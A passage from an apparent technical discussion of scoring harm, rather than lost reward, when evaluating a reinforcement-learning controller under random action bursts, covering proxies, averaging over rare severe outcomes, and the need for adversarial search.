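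The harm score might be a severity grade, a count of injuries or a separate cost signal like those used in constrained reinforcement learning. If the analyst has saved full records of the simulated runs, much of the work is rescoring them. New runs may still be necessary, because Grushin and colleagues stopped sampling once the estimate of lost reward was accurate enough, and harm may be rarer than lost reward and appear later. The runs should also continue, without discounting, until any delayed damage has appeared.

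The alarm may also need a new proxy. The gap between Q-values reflects the reward the controller learned from, so it may have little connection with the harm score. Before using the gap in an alarm, the analyst has to rebuild the lookup table and check that added harm rises with the gap. If it doesn't, the alarm needs a separate network trained to predict harm.

This substitution resolves the objection about severity, because the severity scale determines how much a death counts, whatever the designers put in the reward function. It also resolves the objection on behalf of outsiders if the analyst calculates a separate score for each group and does not subtract one group's gains from another's losses. The score can include irreversible damage too, if someone has listed it.

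A mistaken policy is still a problem, because added harm is measured relative to what the controller does on its own. The second term in the formula would show the danger, so the analyst should report that term separately.

Added harm is still an average, so it also fails to show rare, severe outcomes. On a scale where a death counts as 1,000 and a bruise as 1, a burst that adds a 0.1% chance of a death scores the same as one that always adds a bruise. The analyst can report the worst 1% of runs, but this requires many more simulations.

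A harm score also does not make random actions better at finding deliberate or persistent errors. If one command in 10,000 destroys a database, an attacker would need only one try, but a burst of 32 random commands includes that command about 0.3% of the time, regardless of how the loss is weighted. To measure that danger, the analyst has to search for the damaging command, as Ciftci and colleagues did with their adversary, and use the harm score to decide which result is worst.
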